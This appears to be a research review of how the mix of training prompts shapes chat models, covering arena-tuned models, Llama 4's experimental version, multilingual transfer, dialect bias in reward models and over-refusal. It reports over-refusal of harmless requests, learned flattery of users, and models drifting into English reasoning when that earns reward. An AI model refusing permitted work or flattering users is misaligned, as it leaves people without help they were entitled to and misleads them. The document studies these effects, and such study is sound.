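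They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena share of training data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

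The win rate more than doubled as the share of arena prompts in the training set rose from 0% to 70%. Going from 0% to 30% added 19 points, and going from 30% to 70% added only 7 more. A developer apparently doesn't need to train only on arena prompts to do well on them.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains on the arena don't carry over to other tasks. MMLU is weak evidence for this, because a model learns most of the facts it needs for a multiple-choice test in pretraining. I would not expect any kind of chat data to change the score much.

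The result is equally consistent with arena data making the model better at open-ended requests in general. Testing that would require open-ended prompts from another source, such as WildChat.

MMLU may also fail to detect some losses. For example, Nvidia's RLHF raised a model's ArenaHard score but made the model worse at following exact instructions.

The experiment also changed more than the prompts. Arena examples come with responses, and Singh and colleagues don't specify whose responses the models learned to imitate. If these came from strong models or from vote winners, the models trained on more arena data also learned from better responses. More arena data also meant less of Cohere's math, code and multilingual data. Finally, ArenaHard's prompts come from arena users, who often submit similar prompts, so the training data may have included near-copies of some test questions.

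A cleaner test would have one model write new answers to both sets of prompts, so that only the prompts differed. The experiment also used SFT without a reward model, so it's only indirect evidence about preference training. Still, it shows that a developer with arena data can gain a lot on arena prompts with little effort, since the team trained just three models and didn't tune any settings.

### Meta's experimental Llama 4

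On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with publicly downloadable weights. Around the same time, the arena was testing a different, experimental version. Users noticed that the two behaved differently, and the arena version drew criticism for its long answers and heavy use of emoji.

The arena's operators published a set of the experimental version's responses. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the released version and compared the two sets of responses. In the table below, a score of +1 means the experimental version showed more of a trait on every prompt, and −1 means the released version did. The last column shows how often the response with more of the trait won, among arena comparisons from summer 2024 in which the two responses differed in it.

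| Trait | Arena version compared with released version | Win rate in 2024 arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | +0.97 | 58% |
| More bold and italics | +0.96 | 57% |
| More enthusiastic | +0.95 | 59% |
| More engaging with the user | +0.95 | 51% |
| More personal pronouns | +0.94 | 49% |
| More compliments for the user's question | +0.92 | 57% |
| More casual | +0.83 | 60% |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 | 64% |

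The arena version was longer and more enthusiastic on nearly every prompt. The scores measure how often the versions differed, not by how much, but labeling errors can't explain differences this consistent.

Training on arena votes could have produced much of this style. Voters only mildly favored compliments, but RLHF can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. With $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF multiplies a trait's odds by about 17 if the trait wins 57% of the time, so a model that complimented 10% of questions would end up at about 65%. The votes explain other parts of the style less well. Voters were indifferent to personal pronouns, and they liked responses that followed the requested format, which the arena version did less often than the released one.

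Meta could also have arrived at this style without training on any arena data. Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta models on the arena in the run-up to the release by asking each model who had trained it. The reply from "kronus" was "Llama, trained by Meta." The reply from "spider" described the question as "Very direct and refreshing!" and went on for several more sentences. Meta was evidently testing models with very different styles.

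Picking the best of many variants can raise a score considerably. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the best of 27 should score about 40 to 55 points above the average, depending on the approximation. They also tested two versions of a Cohere model on the arena that had done about equally well on internal measures. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, though with wide margins of error.

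Selection like this is another way for a prompt pool to affect a model's behavior, even if no arena prompt is ever in the training data. The arena's visitors decide which variant looks best, and what they ask determines which qualities they notice. The published responses don't show whether the model's behavior came from this selection, from training on arena votes, or from Meta simply asking for a chattier model. They also don't show whether the prompts or the voters' tastes mattered more.

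Since 2024, the arena's operators have developed ways to control for formatting in the ranking, and in April 2025 they added a similar control for sentiment. These controls adjust the ranking but don't change the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes would still be rewarding long, cheerful answers.

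## Does an English-heavy pool weaken other languages and dialects?

Preference training on English prompts tends to improve a model somewhat in other languages too, but adding a few more languages works better, sometimes even for English. The clearest harm from English-only tuning is that models answer in English when people write in another language. Tuned models also perform worse on some English dialects than on others, but the evidence comes from finished models, so it can't show how much the prompts contributed.

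An English-heavy pool could plausibly either harm or help other languages. If the pool contains almost no Swahili, training does little to correct the chat model's mistakes in Swahili. But a single network handles every language, and much of what raters reward in English, such as answering the question that was asked, is just as useful in Swahili, so training on English could improve Swahili responses too.

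A model's Swahili can improve while its English improves faster, so Swahili speakers gain and still fall further behind. Someone choosing prompts needs to know how good the Swahili would have been with a more balanced pool, and finding out requires training runs that differ only in the mix of languages in their prompts.

### The same prompts in more languages

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT into 22 other languages, so the topics stayed roughly the same while the language changed. They used the prompts to tune Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model that had pretraining and SFT in all 23 languages but no preference training.

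One pool had 50,000 English prompts. Another had 10,000 each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. The team trained on each pool with DPO and also with RLOO, a form of RLHF in which the model writes fresh responses during training and a reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the tuned models' answers with the original Aya's. These are the averages for languages that weren't in the preference training:

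| Method | Prompts | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | English only | 42.9% | 40.9% | 2.0 |
| DPO | Five languages | 43.3% | 39.5% | 3.8 |
| RLOO | English only | 46.3% | 39.3% | 7.0 |
| RLOO | Five languages | 54.9% | 35.5% | 19.4 |

The English-only model won more often than it lost. Its win rate was 46.3%, and the judge declared a tie in about 14% of those comparisons. If a tie counts as half a win, the English-only model scores 53.5% and the five-language model scores 59.7%.

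The table compares each tuned model with its own starting point, so it shows how much preference training improved Aya in each language. A tuned model could win often in a language and still be poor at it.

English-only training therefore helped other languages, but training on five languages helped them more. The English-only average covers 22 languages and the five-language average covers 18, but this can't explain the difference. For it to do so, the English-only model would have had to win only about 8% of the time in the four extra languages (Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese).

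The RLOO runs are unusually good evidence about the effect of prompts, because the team changed only the prompts used for reinforcement learning. The reward model stayed the same, and Aya wrote its own responses. Changing the mix of prompts made a large difference in these runs, although it makes none in the exact solution of the RLHF objective.

The DPO runs are harder to interpret because the responses changed too. Each non-English pair had one answer that Cohere's Command R+ wrote directly in the language and one machine-translated from another model's English answer. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so these pairs taught Aya to avoid text that sounds translated, which the English pairs couldn't do.

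Dang and colleagues attribute RLOO's larger gains to the fresh responses. But they also penalized RLOO much less than DPO for moving away from the original model ($\beta$ was 0.01 for RLOO and 0.5 for DPO), which may have contributed.

English seemed to benefit from the other languages. With RLOO, the margin of wins over losses on English prompts rose from 9 points to 25, although the five-language pool had only a fifth as many English prompts. This is less certain because the test had 200 English prompts, so chance could easily move each figure by six or seven points. But with DPO, splitting the 50,000 prompts among all 23 languages reduced the English margin from 18.5 points to 8.

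Because Aya could already handle all 23 languages, the experiment doesn't show whether preference training can help with a language the model handles poorly. Translated prompts also leave out whatever people ask only in their own language. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that ShareGPT overrepresents Western users, and translating those users' questions into Turkish doesn't add the questions Turkish speakers would ask.

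### Can the reward model learn from English alone?

Reward models seem to transfer between languages quite well. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used one trained only on English preferences, though its base model, Qwen3-8B, is multilingual. The reward model picked the better of two responses 88.2% of the time on a test covering 23 languages.

The team translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and generated 64 responses to each with the chat model. For every prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response with one that scored well below average, then ran DPO on the pairs. After this training, one of their models, EuroLLM-9B, beat its pre-DPO version in all seven languages, with win rates between 53.8% and 58.4%.

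Zhang and colleagues argue that this works because DPO depends only on which response in a pair is better. The reward model may score all Danish text too low, but this does no harm if it still ranks Danish answers correctly against each other. A developer with only English comparisons can therefore train on prompts in other languages, which is much cheaper than hiring raters for each language.

The judge in these tests was also a Qwen model, so it may have shared the reward model's biases. With a different judge, EuroLLM-9B still won in all seven languages, but a smaller model fell slightly behind its earlier version in Danish and English.

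Adding languages can also make a model worse. When Zhang and colleagues used the translated data for SFT instead of DPO, EuroLLM-9B lost 5 to 8 points on standard tests in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which weren't in the training data. DPO raised the same scores by half a point or less. Imitating mediocre translations teaches a model to write the same way, whereas DPO used responses the model had written itself.

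### Answering in the wrong language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) studies language confusion, an easily detected failure in which, for example, someone writes in Korean and the model replies in English, or starts in Korean and switches partway through. The paper measures this with the line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which every line is in the right language.

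Llama 3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, passed 46.0% of the time across 15 languages and never in Korean. In six languages that included Korean, Arabic and Hindi, its base model passed 94.7% of the time and the chat model only 12.1%. A base model can pass by continuing the user's text without answering, so its high score doesn't mean it was useful. But the chat model had clearly become much more likely to switch to English.

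Meta's tuning data isn't public, so Marchisio and colleagues tested the explanation on a model of their own. They tuned the base version of Cohere's Command R on English data alone, and separately on a mix that included other languages. The table gives pass rates for prompts written in the language the user wants, and for English prompts that ask for a reply in another language.

| Training | User writes in the language | English prompt asks for the language |
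|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| English SFT | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| English SFT, then English preference tuning | 74.3% | 85.7% |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3% | 78.2% |
| Multilingual SFT, then multilingual preference tuning | 98.9% | 89.4% |

English SFT lowered the pass rate for people writing in their own language by about 8 points, and English preference tuning lowered it by another 3.5. Most of the drop came before preference tuning. Multilingual SFT data nearly eliminated the problem, even though it was 90% English.

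English tuning worked well for English speakers who wanted a reply in French, although the same pool was badly skewed for another use. Preference tuning on English even improved these replies, probably because the task depends on following an instruction written in English.

Preference tuning also seemed to make stray foreign words more common. Among responses with no wrong-language lines, the share free of stray foreign words fell by 5.3 percentage points with English preference tuning and by 2.1 points with multilingual tuning. English prompts may have made this worse, but they can't be the whole cause.

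The multilingual runs added data to the English set instead of replacing part of it, so they had more data overall. The extra volume is unlikely to matter much here, since more English data wouldn't obviously teach a model to answer in Korean.

The base model already had this skill. With five worked examples in the prompt and no further training, it passed 99.0% of the time, so English-only tuning had made the skill less reliable.

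Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3 8B for the cause of language confusion, using a tool that estimates which words each layer would predict. This smaller chat model passed 36.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% for a version with multilingual tuning.

English words dominated the early and middle layers even when the answer came out in the right language. Words in the user's language became dominant in the last few layers only when the answer succeeded, so the failures seem to come from a late step that puts the content into words.

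Nie and colleagues found the point where Llama switched languages, replaced one token there with the multilingual version's token, and had Llama generate the rest. This raised the pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%.

Newer models still make this mistake. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B on prompts chosen to trigger it, at points where the candidates for the next token included one in another language. The paper reports that the wrong-language token was the model's top choice 56.74% of the time, so random sampling doesn't explain all the errors. But a token in the right language was nearly always in the top three.

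### Balanced prompts can still lead back to English

Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, have a similar problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, gave Qwen3 models 70 competition mathematics problems in each of 11 languages. They counted a response as delivered only if the answer was correct, the working was in the requested language and the model finished.

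In the ten languages other than English, the released 4-billion-parameter model solved 84.3% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, but delivered only 17.9%. In Spanish, French and Arabic, it did almost all its working in English.

SFT on worked solutions in six languages fixed this. In the five non-English languages, the share of responses that showed their working in the right language rose from 39.8% to 99.4%. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 76.2% to 61.4%, but Li and colleagues found a similar loss on English problems after English-only SFT, so the mix of languages wasn't the cause.

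They then ran reinforcement learning on about 17,000 prompts, divided equally among the six languages. When the reward depended only on a correct answer, the model went back to English, and the share of responses with working in the right language fell to 8.7%. When a correct answer earned more if its working was in the right language, the share was 99.8%.

The prompts were evenly balanced in both cases. If using English is the easiest way for a model to get reward, prompts in other languages won't stop it from doing so. The same could happen with a reward model that gives a high score to an English answer to an Arabic question, although Li and colleagues tested only mathematics.

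### How far does training on one language carry?

The largest controlled experiments also use tasks with checkable answers. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues ran SFT 220 times on mathematics and on calling software tools for *English is Not All You Need* (2026). They translated the same examples into every language they added, so adding a language never gave a model new problems.

Training on English plus one other language beat training on English alone in 87.5% of configurations when tested on the added language. It also did better 74.4% of the time on languages that weren't in the training data, and 75% of the time on English. The median gain on English was 3.4 points for mathematics and 0.9 for tool calls.

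Adding a second language also doubled the number of training examples. Dhaliwal and colleagues trained each model for up to six passes and kept its best version, which gave the English-only models a fair chance to catch up. Some of the gain could still come from training on each problem in two forms, whatever the language.

*Multi-SFT* (2026) found a similar pattern in general instruction following. In six of nine cases, models trained on its multilingual data scored higher on the multilingual average than the developers' own SFT versions, and they kept most of their English performance. But the two datasets differ in much more than language, so this is weaker evidence about the language mix.

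In August 2026, a team at Apple published a much broader test of reinforcement learning, *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026). They trained nine models on puzzles and mathematics in 11 languages, one language at a time, and tested each resulting model in all 11. They also trained each model on an even mix of the languages. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, on the kinds of task used in training.

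| Trained on | Tested in English | French | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 20.8 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 32.2 |
| All 11 languages | 23.8 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 20.7 |

Transfer was strong everywhere. Even a model trained only on Swahili gained 20 points in English. But English was often not the best source. Spanish was better for French, and of the ten other languages, English helped Swahili the least.

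Swahili and Telugu gained the most from their own data. The even mix helped Swahili surprisingly little. Although about one prompt in eleven was in Swahili, the gain was 20.7 points, almost the same as from training on Telugu alone. The languages in the mix seem to have had unequal weight in training, despite their equal shares of the prompts.

A 10% share of other languages was enough to stop Command R from wrongly answering in English. This may be because choosing the right language is simple and a model can already do it, whereas solving puzzles in Swahili takes training.

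However, much of the benefit from Swahili data was specific to the kinds of puzzle used in training. On other kinds, Swahili scores rose 7.4 points after training on Swahili and 5.9 after training on English. The models may have learned how particular puzzles are worded in Swahili more than they improved at Swahili in general.

A pool without English can be as skewed as an English-only one. Several models got much worse at difficult mathematics when trained without English prompts, while English-only training mostly avoided this. Some Qwen3 models also did far worse on tasks with English content after training only on Swahili or Telugu.

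These results may overstate how well preferences transfer. Dobler and colleagues used no reward model, because a program could check every answer, and in the runs shown in the table they also rewarded the models for reasoning in English. A sum has the same answer in every language, but a tone that seems friendly in English may seem rude in Japanese. If raters in two languages prefer different responses, training on ratings from one language could teach the model the wrong preference for the other.

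### English-only tuning that wasn't

For models people use, the best evidence comes from comparing published versions before and after tuning. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) makes this comparison for four chat models built on Llama 2 and Mistral, using tests of reading comprehension and question answering in nine languages.

Although the developers mainly targeted English, tuning raised reading comprehension in most languages and never significantly lowered it. On question answering, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

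Ryan and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. Tülu's developers meant to train on English, but 13.1% of the examples were in other languages, which made the model more multilingual than intended. More than four fifths of those examples came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English.

All four models got worse at answering questions in Bengali, by 0.8 to 12.7 points. Tülu's data had 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's had none.

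The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. Tülu's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages, including Bengali, so having only 71 Bengali examples apparently didn't prevent a gain. Tülu and Zephyr also differ in their base models and SFT responses. Ryan and colleagues did no training themselves and acknowledge that they can't isolate any one of these causes.

### Dialects of English

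The same team also tested English from the United States, India and Nigeria. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. They gave the model each transcript up to the correct guess and had it name the word.

The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before tuning to as large as 17.1 points afterward. With the SFT that Zephyr's developers used, Mistral's accuracy rose by 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. Preference tuning had a much smaller effect, although it significantly raised Zephyr's score on American English.

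The base models may not have understood the three dialects equally well. They got only 5 to 8% of the answers right, which left little room for a gap between dialects to appear. Tuning may have created the disparity, or it may have made the models good enough at the game to reveal one that pretraining had left. The dialogues also came from different players, so some sets may have been harder.

Two studies examined how reward models score African American English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite the prompts and responses from 1,843 preference comparisons in this dialect. They then checked whether 17 reward models still picked the response that raters had preferred.

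All 17 reward models did worse on the rewritten text, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One reward model favored a refusal for the first version but a made-up PIN for the second.

The reward models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American English. A chat model trained on those scores would learn to answer in mainstream English. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that didn't.

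But the rewriting may have caused part of the penalty. Its rules can produce text that no one would write, and a reward model could score that text lower because it is odd. When Mire and colleagues used text written by people, six reward models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. That test was also imperfect, because most of the text came from social media and the reward models scored it without a prompt.

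Mire and colleagues found that African American English is rare in preference data and suggest that this partly explains the lower accuracy. They didn't test whether adding more of it would improve accuracy.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten newer reward models and found small, inconsistent differences. They scored the same answer higher after a question in standard English when the topic was algorithms, but higher after one in African American English when the topic was planning.

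These differences may have little effect on training, because RLHF compares responses to the same prompt. If a reward model lowers every score for prompts in one dialect by the same amount, the best response stays the same. Errors in ranking two answers, which Mire and colleagues' accuracy test measures, are the bigger concern.

Yang also found gaps that preference prompts can't explain. Before any tuning, nine base models predicted African American English less well than standard English. Splitting the text into single characters, to rule out the models' usual way of splitting words as the cause, didn't consistently close the accuracy gap. More dialect in the preference pool might help, but some of the problem existed before preference training.

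A biased reward model doesn't always produce a biased chat model. Ryan and colleagues found that Starling's reward model ranked countries much as Americans did in a Gallup poll, but the chat model trained with it hardly picked up that ranking. They suggest that questions about countries rarely came up during training, so the reward model's scores on them had little effect. A reward model's mistakes on prompts in African American English might likewise have little effect on the chat model as long as the pool contains few such prompts. A general preference for mainstream English could have a wider effect, because it can influence the response to any prompt.

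## Does the prompt mix shape what a model refuses?

The prompt mix affects refusals, but the share of unsafe prompts is a poor guide to how often a model will refuse. The refusal rate depends more on whether the pool also contains harmless prompts that resemble the unsafe ones, and on how the example responses word their refusals.

Training on unsafe prompts can make a model refuse more or less, depending on which responses raters preferred. Arena voters tend to favor the model that complies, while Anthropic's crowdworkers tend to favor the one that declines. Models also refuse at different rates in different languages. This may be because safety data is mostly in English, but controlled experiments only partly support that explanation.

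### How much safety data?

Safety data usually pairs unsafe requests with refusals. A model trained on it can start refusing harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) cites an early report of this by Bianchi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that safety-tuned models sometimes gave generic refusals to harmless requests.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that over-refusal nearly doubled in a small Brazilian Portuguese model after its developers expanded the safety data. They increased the number of harmful starting prompts from 50 to 465 but kept the same number of general examples, whose share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%.

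Restoring the share fixed most of this. The model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until the developers gave more weight to examples of helpful answers to such requests. They measured over-refusal at this stage on only 34 prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a cleaner test, because it compares training sets that differ only in their harmless prompts. After training on harmful prompts alone, an 8-billion-parameter model refused 32 to 36% of plain harmless prompts, depending on how the researchers chose the harmful ones. When they mixed in an equal number of harmless prompts worded like attacks, the model refused 14 to 17%.

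This made the model somewhat less safe. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 2.1–3.1% to 5.1–7.9%. The mixed runs also had twice as many examples, but more training alone wouldn't obviously make a model refuse less.

More safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) added varying amounts of safety data while training two chat models on mathematics. With one safety dataset, adding more data made the models less safe. With another, a small amount made them much safer, but larger amounts sometimes made them less safe. The researchers suspect the cause was noisy examples in the first dataset and narrow coverage in the second. Safer models also generally refused more harmless requests.

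### Which harmless prompts?

The choice of harmless prompts can matter far more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares training on about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, with training on 248 that the researchers built around features of the harmful training prompts. The model trained with the 248 examples over-refused less, even though harmful prompts made up a much larger share of its training data.

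In an invented example, a pool has 1,000 unsafe prompts, 50 of which contain the word "kill", and 22,000 harmless ones, 5 of which contain it. Unsafe prompts are about 4% of the pool but 91% of the prompts with "kill". A model that relies on the word will refuse most prompts that contain it, including a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Adding 45 harmless prompts with the word lowers the unsafe share of "kill" prompts from 91% to 50% but hardly changes the unsafe share of the whole pool.

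This is a case of missing coverage. The pool has plenty of harmless prompts, but almost none that a model could mistake for unsafe ones.

The remedy also seems to work only on prompts similar to the ones it covers. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse certain political requests, then added similar requests that the models should answer. Over-refusal of such requests fell by 48 percentage points in one model and 53 in another, while correct refusals fell by 3 to 4 points. Results on XSTest, a broader set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, barely changed. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about medicines therefore probably needs to train it on harmless prompts about medicines.

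### The same prompts with different refusals

Kim and Kim changed over-refusal substantially without changing any prompts. They trained four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 unsafe prompts with safe responses. A typical safe response opens with a stock line, such as an apology for being unable to help, and then explains why. They moved or removed the stock line, or rewrote the explanation.

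These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Safety responses in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered (two test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock line, then explanation | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock line only | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| Explanation, then stock line | 60% | 2%, 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| Explanation that names the request | 80% | 4%, 5% |

Removing the stock line raised the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 39% to 71%, with little loss of safety. The same trend appeared with larger safety datasets. Two developers with identical prompt pools could therefore have very different rates of over-refusal.

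Kim and Kim think the stock line lets the model learn to link words like "shoot" with an apology instead of working out what the person wants. To test this, they added the line only to responses whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, down from 88%. When they chose a different word, the model still answered 88 to 90% of those prompts.

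The results for "money" fit this explanation less well. The model answered 60% of harmless prompts about money when no response had the stock line, and 36% when the line appeared with "money". But the figure also fell to 42% when the line appeared with any of the other words, so the shortcut doesn't depend only on individual words.

Uniform wording may be part of the reason the model refuses harmless prompts. When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of them. Using 15 different refusal lines instead of one raised the share answered from 39% to 55%.

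Kim and Kim trained their models by imitation, with no comparisons between responses. In preference training, the effect of an unsafe prompt also depends on which response is marked as preferred.

### What raters reward

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to identify what raters reward without deciding beforehand what to look for. The paper applies it to seven preference datasets, including arena votes, PRISM and HH-RLHF (the published version of Anthropic's crowdworker data).

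They first convert each response in a pair into an embedding and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct this difference from a few active features. It has 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair.

A feature is only a number at this point, so a language model reads five pairs in which it is strong and describes what separates the responses. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the team drops the feature if the labels don't match its values. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the vote:

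$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ response A has than response B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their lengths. The coefficient $\beta_j$ therefore measures how strongly feature $j$ is associated with winning among pairs with the same difference in length. On average, these features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

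The table shows some of the features related to refusals. The third column is the change in win rate, in percentage points, when a response has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
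| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 | 4% |

Refusal had the largest effect of any arena feature. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one model typically refused a toxic request correctly and the other often complied, so over-refusal doesn't seem to be the main reason. The 16% overstates how common refusals are on the arena as a whole, because the team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and code.

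A developer who mixes arena votes with HH-RLHF trains on contradictory judgments about unsafe requests. The raters' instructions may explain part of the conflict. Anthropic asked its red-teaming workers to pick the more harmful response, while arena visitors vote for whichever response they like. The same person could favor a refusal in one setting and vote against it in the other.

PRISM shows that raters can object to a refusal without wanting anything harmful. Its participants liked neutral answers about religion and politics but disliked models that wouldn't engage.

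### How often does the toxic response win?

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, counted arena votes more directly. They ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on the responses and looked at pairs in which it flagged only one response as toxic. The flagged response won 50.9% of these comparisons, the other response, often a refusal, won 28.0%, and 21.1% were ties.

Zeng and colleagues also give a figure of 72.0%, but it counts ties as well as wins for the toxic response, so it overstates how often voters preferred the toxic one. Without the ties, the toxic response won about 64% of the time, which is close to what Findeis and colleagues found with a different measure of harm.

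The effect was much stronger in a group of prompts about sensitive topics, where the toxic response won 86.8% of the time. On these prompts, two weak models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. The win and tie percentages exactly match 33 wins and 4 ties in 38 comparisons, so the sample may have been that small.

The classifier flagged only 4.7% of arena prompts as toxic, although it misses many toxic messages. A small share of prompts can still strongly affect refusals if the votes on them mostly favor refusing or mostly favor complying.

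### Same prompts, reversed judgments

Movva and colleagues tested whether changing the votes would change what a reward model learns. They found the arena comparisons in which a refusal most clearly lost to an unsafe answer and swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them. The prompts and responses stayed the same, so any change in the reward model had to come from the votes.

They trained one reward model on the original votes and others on the edited ones, all from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tested each one on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to score the correct response highest out of four. On the safety questions, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The reward model trained on the original votes was right only 8.9% of the time, so it had learned to prefer the wrong responses. The one trained with 1,000 votes swapped was right 46.2% of the time.

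The paper's headline safety gain of 37% is the percentage-point difference between those two figures. It measures how much better the reward model ranks responses and doesn't mean that a chat model gave 37% fewer harmful answers. Even the improved reward model failed on more than half of the safety questions. Changes in its accuracy on the rest of the test, including math and instruction following, were within the margin of error.

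The experiment is strong evidence that the same unsafe prompts can train a reward model either for or against refusals. You therefore can't predict from a prompt pool's share of unsafe prompts whether it will make a model refuse more or less. The share still matters because it limits how many judgments about refusals the reward model is trained on. Removing the 1,000 comparisons might also have weakened the preference for unsafe answers, but the reward model would then have had fewer examples of a refusal being preferred.

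The edited votes also changed the arena's ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50. These shifts are surprisingly large given how rarely arena responses differ in harm. One reason may be that the team had removed math and coding questions, so refusals affected the ranking more than they do on the full arena.

### Do people complain about refusals?

Ordinary chat logs give a different picture from the arena. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in users' next messages, such as thanks, corrections and rephrased requests. From both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, they sampled 1,000 turns that drew praise, 1,000 that drew complaints and 1,000 at random.

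Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% in WildChat. The rate was about the same whether users praised the response, complained about it or did neither. Most complaints therefore seem to be about unsatisfactory answers rather than refusals, so they would be of little use for training a model when to refuse.

However, this method misses people who give up after a refusal. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied them using LMSYS-Chat-1M and a newer release of WildChat. A chatbot's output is partly random, so it may refuse a risky request from one person and answer a nearly identical one from another. Kireyev compared how often people sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

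In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The prompts in each comparison are very similar, so differences in what people asked are unlikely to explain the result. People who leave don't complain, so complaints probably understate how much users dislike refusals.

Rewarding responses that users praise could also weaken a model's refusals, even though refusals are rare in the log. Liu and colleagues noticed that people tended to praise models for going along with improper requests, and that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. *WildReward* (2026) builds a reward model from users' reactions and uses a language model to separate justified refusals from unjustified ones.

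Experiments suggest that people other than arena visitors also dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the model had made up, although an explanation helped. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while whether the user had meant harm explained only 0.04%. If raters generally judge this way, changing the prompt mix may do little to change their view of refusals, but clearer instructions might change it.

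### Refusals in English and Swahili

Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked two models to complete 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, in English and in Swahili. A typical prompt was "A [group] is known for". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

Of the 169 refusals, 104 were in the category of race and ethnicity. The paper gives 17.8% as the refusal rate for "Black person", but this looks like a mistake, because each group appeared in 50 sentences and its refusal rate should be a multiple of 2%. However, 30 refusals would be 17.8% of the 169, which would mean that GPT-5.2 refused 60% of the English sentences about a Black person.

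The researchers call these false refusals because the sentences are neutral. That is debatable, since asking what an ethnic group is known for invites a stereotype. In the race and ethnicity category, 39% of GPT-5.2's English completions and 51% of its Swahili completions contained a stereotype.

The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 reacts to particular English words because its safety training was mostly in English. This is plausible, but other explanations fit the result equally well. GPT-5.2's Swahili may be too weak for it to recognize some of the groups. A separate filter, if OpenAI uses one, might work better in English. The machine translation also contained errors, including a made-up word for "Sikh", which could have removed whatever would have triggered a refusal.

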